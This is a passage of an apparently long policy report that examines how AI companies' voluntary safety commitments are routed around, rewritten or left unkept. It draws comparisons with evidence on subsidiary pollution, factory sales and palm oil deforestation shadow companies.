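Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have frontier safety frameworks, and all sell other developers' models. Amazon's safeguards apply to "an Amazon frontier model", which would exclude Claude even when it runs on Amazon's computers. It is unclear from the scope section of Google's framework, or from METR's extracts of Microsoft's, whether either framework covers outside developers' models. Microsoft tested Grok 4, but its launch post and model card mention general safety tests, not the framework's thresholds.

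The Seoul promise not to "develop or deploy" a model that remains too dangerous is just as unclear. A cloud company that offers a model to thousands of customers arguably deploys it, but the company could read the promise as covering only the models it built.

This uncertainty has little effect on Claude, because Anthropic's safety policy applies to its models on any cloud. It matters more for DeepSeek's R1 on Microsoft's cloud and Alibaba's Qwen on Amazon's. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so those commitments cover these sales only if they bind the cloud company as a seller. But even a strict cloud company could do little to limit the use of these models, because both developers have published the weights and a customer it turned away could run them elsewhere.

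## Structural gaps compared with rewritten and unkept commitments

A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can delete it from its website, or leave it there and not keep it. Both are easier than moving work to a subsidiary or a reseller. If companies mostly do one of these, closing structural gaps would not make commitments much more reliable.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

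*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on unkept promises. It examines the 15 companies that accepted the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

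Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Their scores matched in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%, although Wang and colleagues reported 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

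Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed results give 23% and 10 companies, because Palantir receives full marks there and none in the summary. On either count, most of the companies had published no adequate evidence that they protected their weights.

A company that scored zero on a promise may still have acted on it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, since the details could help a thief. It may also not be allowed to disclose what it has told a government.

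The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but eight of them made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Vague wording also makes the commitments easier to meet. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. He said that even a reward scheme that excluded many flaws in a company's models "arguably complies".

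The study therefore supports the objection only in part. It found poor disclosure, which may or may not reflect broken promises. It was also not designed to detect structural gaps, because it scored each company under its trade name and usually assessed only its flagship model. A sale through a reseller or an investment in a weapons maker would not have lowered the score. Inflection scored 37% at the end of 2024, nine months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft, and a reader could not tell from that score that they had gone.

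Wang and colleagues identified a related problem in the AI supply chain, where one company may train a model, another host it and a third build a product on it. The White House asked all of them for essentially the same promises, so companies that largely don't develop models promised to protect model weights. The researchers recommend writing each commitment either for a particular company, especially one that works at several levels of the chain, or for one level, with a clear list of the companies in it. They cite the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties for their different platforms.

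Under this approach, Microsoft would make one set of promises as a developer and another as a seller of OpenAI's models. That could close the gap in cloud resale, but it would do less about subsidiaries and minority stakes, where the problem is who controls a company, regardless of its place in the supply chain.

### Google deletes its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and argued that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI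 for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the post did not mention the deleted promises.

Those are reasons for Google to do more national security work, but they don't explain why it had to drop the whole ban. The 2018 principles already allowed military work such as search and rescue, and Google could have narrowed the ban to particular kinds of weapon.

Human Rights Watch objected that AI can "complicate accountability" for life-or-death battlefield decisions, as the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* reported. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights compared Google's old and new AI principles in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). The old principles ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened human rights principles. The new ones promise due diligence to align Google's work with "user goals", "social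 responsibility" and human rights principles. The centre called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

That may be too harsh, because a serious internal review can still stop a project. But outsiders never see that review, whereas they could check the old pledge against a contract. Google has kept the new approach, and its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the revised principles as still guiding its work.

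### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would have to stop if a model became dangerously capable before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse but turned some tougher future measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights.

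Anthropic mainly argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also reported that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but later research, including a laboratory trial, had not shown that the risk was high either.

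Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old rules, Anthropic could have been forced to pause, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

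The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

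Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, came to prefer that Anthropic openly revise its promise rather than leave it in place and not keep it in practice. They also valued Anthropic's new duty to publish regular risk reports, though these still rely largely on the company's own account. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the reports.

In November 2026 more critics, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February revision in a public post, and Karnofsky defended it at length the same day, so "quietly" does not describe that revision. The signatories may have had other changes in mind.

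Later that month, Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it might extend the delay in January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejected a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable," but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

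The six-week delay shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. It does not refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because it is a much smaller setback than the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared. Anthropic could also end the delay at any time without breaking its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version on 2 December, states that the company "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

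Extending the promises to every affiliate would not have prevented either revision. Google and Anthropic each changed a promise about their own conduct, and they could have deleted a broader one just as easily.

### Sorting the documented cases

Showing that a company failed to keep a commitment is harder than showing that it rewrote one, because the company often disputes what it promised. Gallagher describes three such disputes.

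In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

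That same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google first said the evaluation of an older model applied, then said it had run additional tests.

The table sorts these disputes and the public commitments from earlier sections into the three categories. It leaves out private arrangements, such as the review board that Microsoft bypassed in India.

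| Commitment | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's military ban, 2023 | Routed around | Strong: both companies confirmed that the ban did not cover Microsoft's service |
| Google's 2018 pledge and its stakes in Cogniac and CAPE | Possibly routed around | Weak: the pledge may have allowed this work even inside Google |
| DeepMind's assurance about patient data | Possibly routed around | Weak: the Streams team moved to Google, but the move itself did not link the data with Google's products |
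| OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | Rewritten | Strong: the wording changed |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge, 2025 | Rewritten | Strong: the wording changed |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2026 | Rewritten | Strong: Anthropic announced it |
| xAI's promise of a safety framework | Not carried out on time | Strong: the full version came six months late |
| Inflection's promise of a safety framework | Apparently not carried out | Fairly strong: METR's comparison of twelve frameworks includes none from Inflection |
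| xAI's limit on dishonest models | Possibly not carried out | Disputed by xAI |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Possibly not carried out | Disputed by OpenAI |
| Google's promise to evaluate improved models | Possibly not carried out | Disputed by Google |

In the six cases with strong or fairly strong evidence, companies rewrote three commitments, did not carry out two as promised, and routed around one. Counting the doubtful cases, they routed around three of eleven. On these numbers, the objection is right that companies change or neglect commitments more often than they route around them.

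However, the count is too small and uneven to support a percentage. It gives Anthropic's revision, which affects every powerful model the company will train, the same weight as a late document from xAI. It also excludes gaps that no company is known to have used, such as the doubt over whether xAI's promises bind SpaceX.

Structural cases are also harder to find. Anyone can compare two versions of a web page, and the press reported Google's deletion the same day. Finding a structural gap in use may take a contract, an internal email or a source inside the company. Google employees showed The Intercept emails about Gradient, and WIRED did not report the Pentagon's 2023 tests of OpenAI's models until March 2026. Other cases may remain hidden in unpublished agreements. Searching for structural cases also creates the opposite bias, because it will turn up more of them than a random sample of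 failed promises would.

The objection also assumes that a company looks for the easiest way out of a promise. Nothing in the cases above proves that anyone chose a structure to escape one. A company that could easily rewrite a promise may still leave a gap in it because nobody has checked which entities the promise covers.

Rewriting a commitment also has disadvantages that a structural gap avoids. Google and Anthropic both drew public criticism within days of rewriting theirs, whereas Microsoft's sales to the Pentagon left OpenAI's ban looking intact. And a single company cannot rewrite a shared commitment. Each of the sixteen organisations that signed the Seoul commitments can revise its own framework, but not the commitments themselves.

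### Whether a gap can come before a rewrite

OpenAI's military ban appears in the table twice because Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models to government agencies seven months before OpenAI removed the ban. A structural gap like this could make a company more or less likely to rewrite its commitment later.

Suppose Alder Labs bans military use of its model, and so gives up $100 million a year that an army would pay for it. If the cloud company Elm sells the model to the army under Elm's own rules and passes on $30 million a year, the ban costs Alder Labs only $70 million a year, so Alder Labs has less reason to delete it. But the ban also achieves less, because the army has the model anyway. Employees who would have fought to keep the ban may decide it is no longer worth defending.

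Google's record fits the first effect. Its 2018 pledge never covered investments, and the company kept it for more than six years before deleting it. OpenAI's shorter sequence of events fits the second, but OpenAI said it wanted national security work of its own, which would have been a sufficient reason even without Microsoft's sales. There is no public evidence that those sales influenced the decision. Anthropic's revision is not known to have involved a structural gap, since the company's stated reasons concerned competition and the difficulty of measuring risk.

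## Evidence from industrial pollution that harm moves across company boundaries

The documented AI cases are too few to show how often a company's structure changes its behaviour, but pollution researchers have much more data. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the Toxics Release Inventory, in which thousands of factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release into the air, water and ground. Researchers have matched these figures with ownership records to see how corporate groups handle their most polluting work.

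### The Bestfoods ruling

A parent company has less reason to prevent a subsidiary's pollution if someone else will pay for the damage. Akey and Appel (2021) tested this idea in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, using a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling on who must clean up toxic sites.

The ruling concerned a 1980 law, known as Superfund, that makes polluters pay for cleanups even after a site has closed. It applies to anyone who "owned or operated" the site when the dumping happened. The direct owner is often a subsidiary, which may not have enough money to pay for the cleanup. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, so a subsidiary with assets of $10 million would leave $33 million for somebody else to pay.

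The case involved a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. A subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) bought it in 1965. The plant got a new owner in 1972, and inspectors later found "thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste" at the site. The government sued the parent company, among others, to recover cleanup costs.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), a parent company is liable for pollution from a subsidiary's plant in only two situations. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) calls these derivative and direct liability. Derivative liability arises when a court "pierces the corporate veil", meaning that it disregards the legal separation between the companies because the parent has abused it, for example to commit fraud. Direct liability arises when the parent itself operated the polluting plant.

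A parent company can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and set its general policies without becoming directly liable for cleanup costs. It could become liable if one of its own employees, with no post at the subsidiary, controlled waste disposal at the subsidiary's plant. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) explained that direct liability depends on the parent's relationship with the plant, not with the subsidiary. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, complained that the Court had not defined which activities amount to operating a plant.

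A parent can therefore usually refuse a subsidiary money for cleaner equipment and still avoid the bill if the subsidiary goes bankrupt.

### What happened to pollution after the ruling

Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in seven of the eleven regions that the study covers had been willing to make a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, and some required only that it had the power to control it. Courts in the other four regions already required piercing the veil before a parent had to pay. The ruling therefore gave parents much more protection in the seven regions and little or none in the other four.

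Akey and Appel compared the two sets of regions using difference-in-differences. Suppose Rowan Chemicals, an invented company, has one subsidiary plant in California, where the ruling increased Rowan's protection, and another in Texas, where Rowan already had that protection.

| Rowan's plant | Yearly emissions before the ruling | Yearly emissions after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 100 tonnes | 98 tonnes | −2 tonnes |
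| Texas | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes | −10 tonnes |

The ruling led to an estimated 8 extra tonnes of emissions a year in California, even though emissions there fell. They fell by 2 tonnes, but might have fallen by 10 without the ruling, as they did at the Texas plant. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −2 − (−10) = 8.

This estimate is right only if both groups of plants would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Researchers can't observe that directly, but Akey and Appel found no sign that the groups' trends were diverging before 1998.

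Their data ran from 1994 to 2003 and covered the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, and focused on releases to the ground, such as waste in landfills, because Superfund cleanups mostly deal with contaminated land.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. The increase was about 17% for plants whose parents were listed on a stock exchange. The extra pollution included chemicals known to harm people. Emissions to air and water showed no clear change.

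If a regional boom or a change in local attitudes had caused the increase, plants with no parent company should have polluted more too, but they did not.

The extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on prevention. Plants reported pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, 15% to 17% less often. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, continued as before. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase.

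This is good evidence of cause and effect, because a court changed the law and companies had not chosen which legal test their region used. The main weakness is that the ruling affected whole regions, and there were only eleven. An unrelated change in a few of them could distort the result, although the result held when the researchers left out each region in turn. Another weakness is that factories report their own emissions. However, the EPA can punish false reports, and in one audit its estimates were within 3% of the factories' own in most industries.

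The evidence on motive is less direct. Protection from a subsidiary's debts is most valuable to a parent when the subsidiary might not be able to pay them. Pollution rose mainly among subsidiaries with weaker credit records, and it rose more where the parent was closer to financial trouble. This fits a financial motive, but Akey and Appel warn that these companies also differed from the rest in other ways.

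Shareholders appear to have valued the protection. Shares in parent companies with many affected plants gained roughly 1% around the time the Court heard arguments, but did not move noticeably when it announced its decision.

The risk of an unpaid cleanup bill moved from the parent to the public. The study does not show companies moving waste from one subsidiary to another. Akey and Appel tested whether parents had shifted chemicals between plants and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the increase.

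### Where chemical companies keep their polluting sites

A large company often owns subsidiaries that own further subsidiaries. In 2013 the Dow Chemical Company had 33 US subsidiaries in five layers. *Sweeping it under the rug* (Lee and Bansal, 2024) examines whether polluting work tends to happen in the lower layers, where more companies separate it from the parent.

The study mapped about 7,400 American sites, from offices to factories, belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups headquartered in the United States. A site counted as polluting if it appeared in the EPA's inventory. The estimates in the last column of the table adjust for size, age, industry, location and other factors.

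| Layers between the site and the parent | Sites | Polluting sites | Share polluting | Estimated chance that a site pollutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the parent's own sites) | 3,425 | 434 | 12.7% | 14.4% |
| One | 3,061 | 527 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Two | 791 | 141 | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Three | 181 | 23 | 12.7% | 19.0% |
| Four or more (estimate is for four) | 64 | 15 | 23.4% | 20.8% |

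The estimates rise steadily with each layer below the parent, but the actual share of sites that polluted does not. Sites three layers down were no more likely to pollute than the parent's own, and very few sites lay deeper than that. The parent or a subsidiary directly below it owned 84% of the polluting sites, although a summary by the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, describes the highest-polluting sites as overwhelmingly distant from the parent.

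The pattern was stronger where environmental rules were stricter. Lee and Bansal measured each state's strictness by its environmental spending per person and inspections per factory. For parents based in strict states, the estimated chance that a site pollutes rose from 14.3% among the parent's own sites to 33.6% four layers down. For parents in lenient states, it hardly changed. The site's location also mattered. For sites in strict states, the chance rose from 13.9% to 25.1%.

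Lee and Bansal interpret this pattern as a sign that corporate groups protect their parent companies from legal trouble. They considered two other explanations. Groups may keep management at the top and production lower down, or headquarters may pay less attention to distant subsidiaries. They argue that neither explains why the pattern is stronger in strict states, where a parent has most to fear from the regulator.

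That makes protection a plausible motive but does not prove it. For example, a parent in a strict state might have bought chemical companies and left their factories where they were in the hierarchy. Lee and Bansal acknowledge that they could not test companies' intentions. They suggest that groups developing AI might shield their main business in the same way, but they have no data on this.

The study's best-known figure comes from a separate analysis of how much pollution each of 1,186 plants produced between 2010 and 2019. Each extra layer between a plant and its parent company was associated with 39% higher emissions from that plant, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of a very poisonous chemical counts for more than a pound of a milder one.

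The 39% figure therefore means that a plant with a toxicity-weighted total of 100 would have a total of about 139 if it were one layer further from its parent and otherwise similar. It does not mean that a corporate group's total pollution rises by 39% when the group adds a layer of subsidiaries. Without the toxicity weights, and with more plants in the sample, the association is much weaker, at about 14% per layer on the same logarithmic scale.

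The published equation includes a separate baseline for each plant, so the 39% estimate depends on plants whose distance from the parent changed during the decade. But a reorganisation that moved a plant down a layer might also have changed other things, such as its managers or products.

Cause and effect may run in both directions. Lee and Bansal found that groups with more layers polluted more over the next year or two, and that groups that polluted more then added layers. More layers might weaken a parent's supervision, while a group with dirty operations might add layers to protect itself, and the data cannot separate these possibilities.

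### Selling the factory

A company can also sell a polluting factory to a company outside its corporate group. Suppose Rowan's factories release 500 tonnes of toxic waste a year, and those of a smaller company, Hazel, release 50. Rowan sells Hazel a factory that releases 100 tonnes. Rowan's total falls by 20% and Hazel's triples, but together they still release 550 tonnes. Anyone who judges Rowan only by the factories it owns will think it has become cleaner.

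In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) found that real sales often follow this pattern. "Greenwashing" means appearing to reduce environmental harm without reducing it. They examined 888 deals between 2000 and 2020. These deals covered 1,105 factories, according to Duchin and colleagues' 2022 working paper, which is also the source of the detailed figures below.

On average, factories that were sold showed no clear change afterward in total emissions, emissions relative to output or efforts to prevent pollution, compared with factories that kept the same owner. The buyers' and sellers' other factories did not become cleaner either.

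In the study, an owner had about a 0.29% chance of selling a given factory in any year. The chance was 0.13 percentage points higher for the most polluting quarter of factories than for the least polluting quarter. Bad publicity about a company's environmental record, such as news of a fine, raised its chance of selling a polluting factory by 1.3 percentage points, nearly doubling the average rate. Such publicity had no similar link with sales of non-polluting assets.

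Buyers tended to face less pressure than sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points more likely to have no ESG rating, which many investors use to judge a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. They were also 4.8 points more likely to have had no recent environmental incident. These gaps are modest, so many sales must have been between companies under similar pressure.

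Some sellers could keep using a factory's products after the sale if they did business with the buyer. To look for such ties, Duchin and colleagues compared each real buyer with five other companies in the same industry that had bought assets elsewhere. A company that already had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller was 34 percentage points more likely to be the real buyer. After the deal, sellers were also more likely to start a new business relationship with the buyer than with the other five companies. These results don't show that most buyers had existing ties to the seller.

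After the sales, sellers' overall ESG ratings rose by about 22% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies' scores vary, and their environmental ratings rose by 27% of a standard deviation. Sellers also talked more about sustainability in calls with investors. Their costs from EPA enforcement fell by more than 70%, which is less surprising because a company normally stops paying for breaches at a factory once it sells the factory.

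These findings suggest that public pressure leads some companies to sell polluting factories, but they do not show that the sellers meant to deceive anyone. Qiping Xu, one of the researchers, said in Moist (2025), *The Pollution Shell Game*, that the sales were "perfectly legal", and blamed rating systems based mainly on what a company owns. A seller might also have wanted cash or a simpler business. Sold factories survived as long as similar unsold ones, so the researchers ruled out one innocent explanation, that companies were selling factories near the end of their lives.

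The evidence on cause and effect is weaker than in the Bestfoods study because companies chose which factories to sell. Comparing sold factories with similar unsold ones helps, but it cannot show what the old owner would have done, and an owner under heavy public pressure might eventually have cleaned the factory up. The average may also have stayed the same because some sales made factories cleaner while others made them dirtier.

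### Evidence that points the other way

Duchin and colleagues found that factory buyers were less likely than sellers to default on their debts, so the typical sale did not leave a factory with a company too weak to pay for a cleanup. If sellers were mainly trying to exploit bankruptcy protection, one would expect buyers to be more likely to default.

Among publicly traded companies, buyers also released less toxic waste than sellers and had better environmental ratings. The buyers' smaller size may explain some of the difference in emissions. Still, polluting factories do not always go to companies with worse environmental records, even though the factories in this sample did not become cleaner on average.

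Private ownership does not necessarily mean more pollution either. Akey and Appel cite earlier research by Shive and Forster, who found that publicly traded companies were more likely to pollute than private ones. In Akey and Appel's own data, when plants with publicly traded parents released a chemical to the ground, the median amount was 8,472 pounds, about four times the median for all plants. Publicly traded companies tend to run larger plants, so this comparison does not show that a private buyer would run the same factory more cleanly. But it weakens the assumption that less public scrutiny means more pollution.

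Duchin and colleagues left out sales involving financial companies, including private equity firms, which buy businesses to improve and resell them. Their results therefore don't show whether such owners invest in cleaner equipment or cut spending on it.

Companies under strong pressure from ESG investors had lower direct emissions but sometimes shifted pollution to their suppliers, according to Strategic Management Explorer's description of a study by Yan, Zhang and Li. The abstract of the study, *ESG investing and pollution outsourcing*, reports that the shift was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when investors could help companies obtain green technology. The researchers call this last finding suggestive, but it points to a practical difference between pressing a company to look cleaner and helping it pollute less.

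## Evidence from deforestation and climate pledges

Most corporate promises to protect forests or cut climate emissions are voluntary, so they are a closer parallel to AI commitments than pollution laws, which carry penalties. The palm oil industry is an especially useful case because campaigners have spent years investigating who owns the companies that clear forest.

Food and cosmetics companies use palm oil in many products, and growers in Indonesia have cleared large areas of rainforest to produce it. Since 2013, many traders and brands have adopted "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies. These companies promise not to clear natural forest, plant on carbon-rich peatland or exploit workers and local communities, and not to buy from companies that do.

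By 2020 these policies covered about 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026). A grower that openly clears forest can therefore lose most of its buyers. But if its owners clear the forest through a company that buyers don't connect with the grower, they can keep both the new plantation and the customers.

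### Undeclared sister companies

Chain Reaction Research's *Shadow Companies Present Palm Oil Investor Risks and Undermine NDPE Efforts* (2018) described two ways palm oil companies can get around their pledges of no deforestation, no peat and no exploitation (NDPE). The owners of a listed company can hold other plantations privately, often through relatives. The listed company can also wait for a complaint about a plantation and then sell it to someone with close ties to the company.

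Sawit Sumbermas Sarana, an Indonesian grower, sold a subsidiary in December 2015 after a complaint to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the industry's main certification body. The RSPO closed the case in May 2016 because Sawit Sumbermas "no longer owned or controlled" the subsidiary. Yet records from February 2016 listed Sawit Sumbermas's headquarters as the subsidiary's address, and Sawit Sumbermas's commercial director was still running it. The subsidiary cleared 3,017 hectares of forest between October 2015 and December 2017.

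Another grower, Bintang Harapan Desa, told buyers in 2017 that it had cut ties with a plantation where it had recently begun clearing forest. The plantation's new owner was a company belonging to one of Bintang's employees, a former director.

Shared addresses and managers don't prove who receives the profits, and an employee can buy a plantation independently. Chain Reaction Research estimated that ten of the 100 companies in its sample cleared 40,000 hectares in 2017, 75% of the sample's total. Several of the ten had complex ownership structures, but the 40,000 hectares include clearing by companies that growers openly owned.

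### The evidence against First Resources

First Resources is a large palm oil producer listed in Singapore, and Indonesia's Fangiono family owns most of it. The company joined the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) in 2008 and promised in 2015 to stop clearing forest. Campaigners suspected that it also controlled three groups that were still clearing forest: FAP Agri, Ciliandry Anky Abadi (CAA) and New Borneo Agri, now known as KAS.

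The Gecko Project's *Chasing Shadows* (2023) draws on journalists' interviews with 14 people who had worked for First Resources, FAP Agri or New Borneo Agri between 2011 and 2022. Many described the three groups as one business. Graduates of First Resources' training centre went to work on the other groups' plantations, and some FAP Agri staff sang the First Resources company song every morning. Three former employees said the same executive had overseen all three groups' operations in East Kalimantan province.

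Company documents supported part of this account. A firm in the British Virgin Islands, a jurisdiction that keeps shareholders' names secret, had owned most of New Borneo Agri since 2017. The firm's only registered director worked for First Resources and was a nephew of the Fangiono family's patriarch. A First Resources legal officer had authority to represent New Borneo Agri's shareholders.

FAP Agri's forest clearing rose from a few hundred hectares to more than 8,000 in 2008, the year First Resources joined the RSPO. New Borneo Agri cleared 4,000 hectares in 2015, the year of First Resources' pledge. In total, the other companies that the family allegedly controlled cleared more than 95,000 hectares after First Resources joined the RSPO. The timing fits the idea that the family moved clearing out of First Resources, though changes in palm oil prices or permits could also partly explain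 the timing.

The evidence was weaker for CAA. Corporate records connected its owners to the Fangiono family, but the three former CAA employees the journalists interviewed had not worked for the other groups.

First Resources denied owning or controlling any of the groups. It said that New Borneo Agri was "not a subsidiary, an associated company, nor a related party", and that FAP Agri was a supplier with its own management. FAP Agri also denied the connection.

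*Investigations into Singapore palm oil firm find family ties to Borneo deforesters* (Hicks, 2026) reports that First Resources' chief executive, Ciliandra Fangiono, repeated the denial in October 2026, saying the companies had no connection through family ties. His statement is hard to reconcile with FAP Agri's 2020 stock market listing, which revealed his sister as its major shareholder.

After the 2023 investigation, eight international brands, including Danone and Procter & Gamble, said they would stop using First Resources' palm oil, according to ICIJ's *Deforestation Inc*. But Mongabay reported that supplier lists for PepsiCo in 2024 and General Mills in 2025 still included First Resources' mills. Brands often buy through refiners that mix oil from many mills, so dropping one producer can be slow.

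In 2026, two environmental groups published new evidence of links between the companies and accused First Resources of misleading investors and customers (Alecci, 2026, *New evidence links Singapore palm oil giant to Indonesian deforesters, despite denials*). Investigators for one group, Rainforest Action Network, followed trucks from a KAS mill to a First Resources terminal and said workers there mixed KAS's oil with oil from other sources. Ciliandra said First Resources did not buy from KAS. First Resources could handle KAS's oil at its terminal without buying it, and sharing a terminal doesn't prove common ownership. But if the investigators are right, First Resources' customers could still receive oil from newly cleared land.

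### How the definition of a group decided the case

Campaigners took the dispute to the RSPO in 2021. After hiring an independent investigator, its complaints panel ruled in August 2025 that First Resources had not broken the membership rules by leaving the other companies out of its group. The complaints about deforestation and abuses of workers' rights depended on First Resources controlling those companies, so the panel dismissed them too, without finding that the companies had avoided deforestation.

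The published decision refers to the other companies by letter. Campaigners believe they know which is which.

| Company | What the panel accepted | Why it stayed outside the group | Result if sharing an owner were enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, believed to be FAP Agri | It shared a beneficial owner with First Resources | It was not an RSPO member | Inside the group |
| B, believed to be CAA | It had family ties to First Resources' owners | Relatives are legally separate people, so family ties did not amount to control | Inside only if the rules treat relatives as one owner |
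| D, believed to be New Borneo Agri | Secrecy laws hid its ownership | There was too little evidence of control | Unknown unless the owner's name becomes public |

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or profits from a company, whatever name appears in the register. The RSPO's 2020 membership rules appear to cover Company A. Forest Peoples Programme's *Why the RSPO’s Latest Appeals Decision* quotes clause 7.3.5, which treats entities "owned or controlled by the same beneficial owner" as part of a group. The RSPO summarised its rule change in similar terms.

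The RSPO told Mongabay that it could not treat a non-member as part of a group because it had no power to suspend or punish non-members. But a company can belong to a group even if the RSPO cannot punish it, and the RSPO could have punished First Resources for failing to declare Company A. Campaigners pointed to another clause that requires a parent company to apply for membership on behalf of its whole palm oil group.

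One fair argument for the panel's narrower reading is that a family can own two companies without either controlling the other. First Resources might have no more power over FAP Agri than Alder Labs has over its sister company, Alder Robotics. The panel relied on a clause on corporate control that the rules also contain, and on that reading First Resources is responsible only for companies it controls. If common ownership is enough, First Resources can lose its certification because of a sister company's conduct, which gives the family a reason to stop the clearing.

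First Resources had told the panel that Company A was an "ad-hoc supplier". Yet its 2023 annual report listed about $100 million of transactions with FAP Agri, roughly 10% of group sales, in a category reserved for related parties. Singapore's stock exchange uses a broader test than the RSPO, so the relationship counted under the exchange's disclosure rules but not under the RSPO's definition of a group.

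The panel suspended First Resources for three months for playing down this relationship. The company replied that the two descriptions served different regulatory and commercial purposes and that it had concealed nothing. MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025) reports that the company remained a member during the suspension, which it called an administrative sanction unrelated to its environmental practices.

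An appeals panel upheld both parts of the ruling in December 2025. Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for communities affected by plantations, complained that the appeals panel had set the beneficial-ownership clause aside. First Resources has stressed that the original panel "did not find evidence of hidden operations or deliberate concealment". However, the panel could not see who owned Company D.

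Campaigners want companies in such cases to be required to prove that they do not control a linked business. They also want the RSPO to adopt the Accountability Framework's definition of a corporate group, according to Forest Peoples Programme's *Civil society organisations call for reform of RSPO membership rules*. The RSPO has acknowledged gaps in its rules and begun revising them.

### Whether the pledges reduced deforestation

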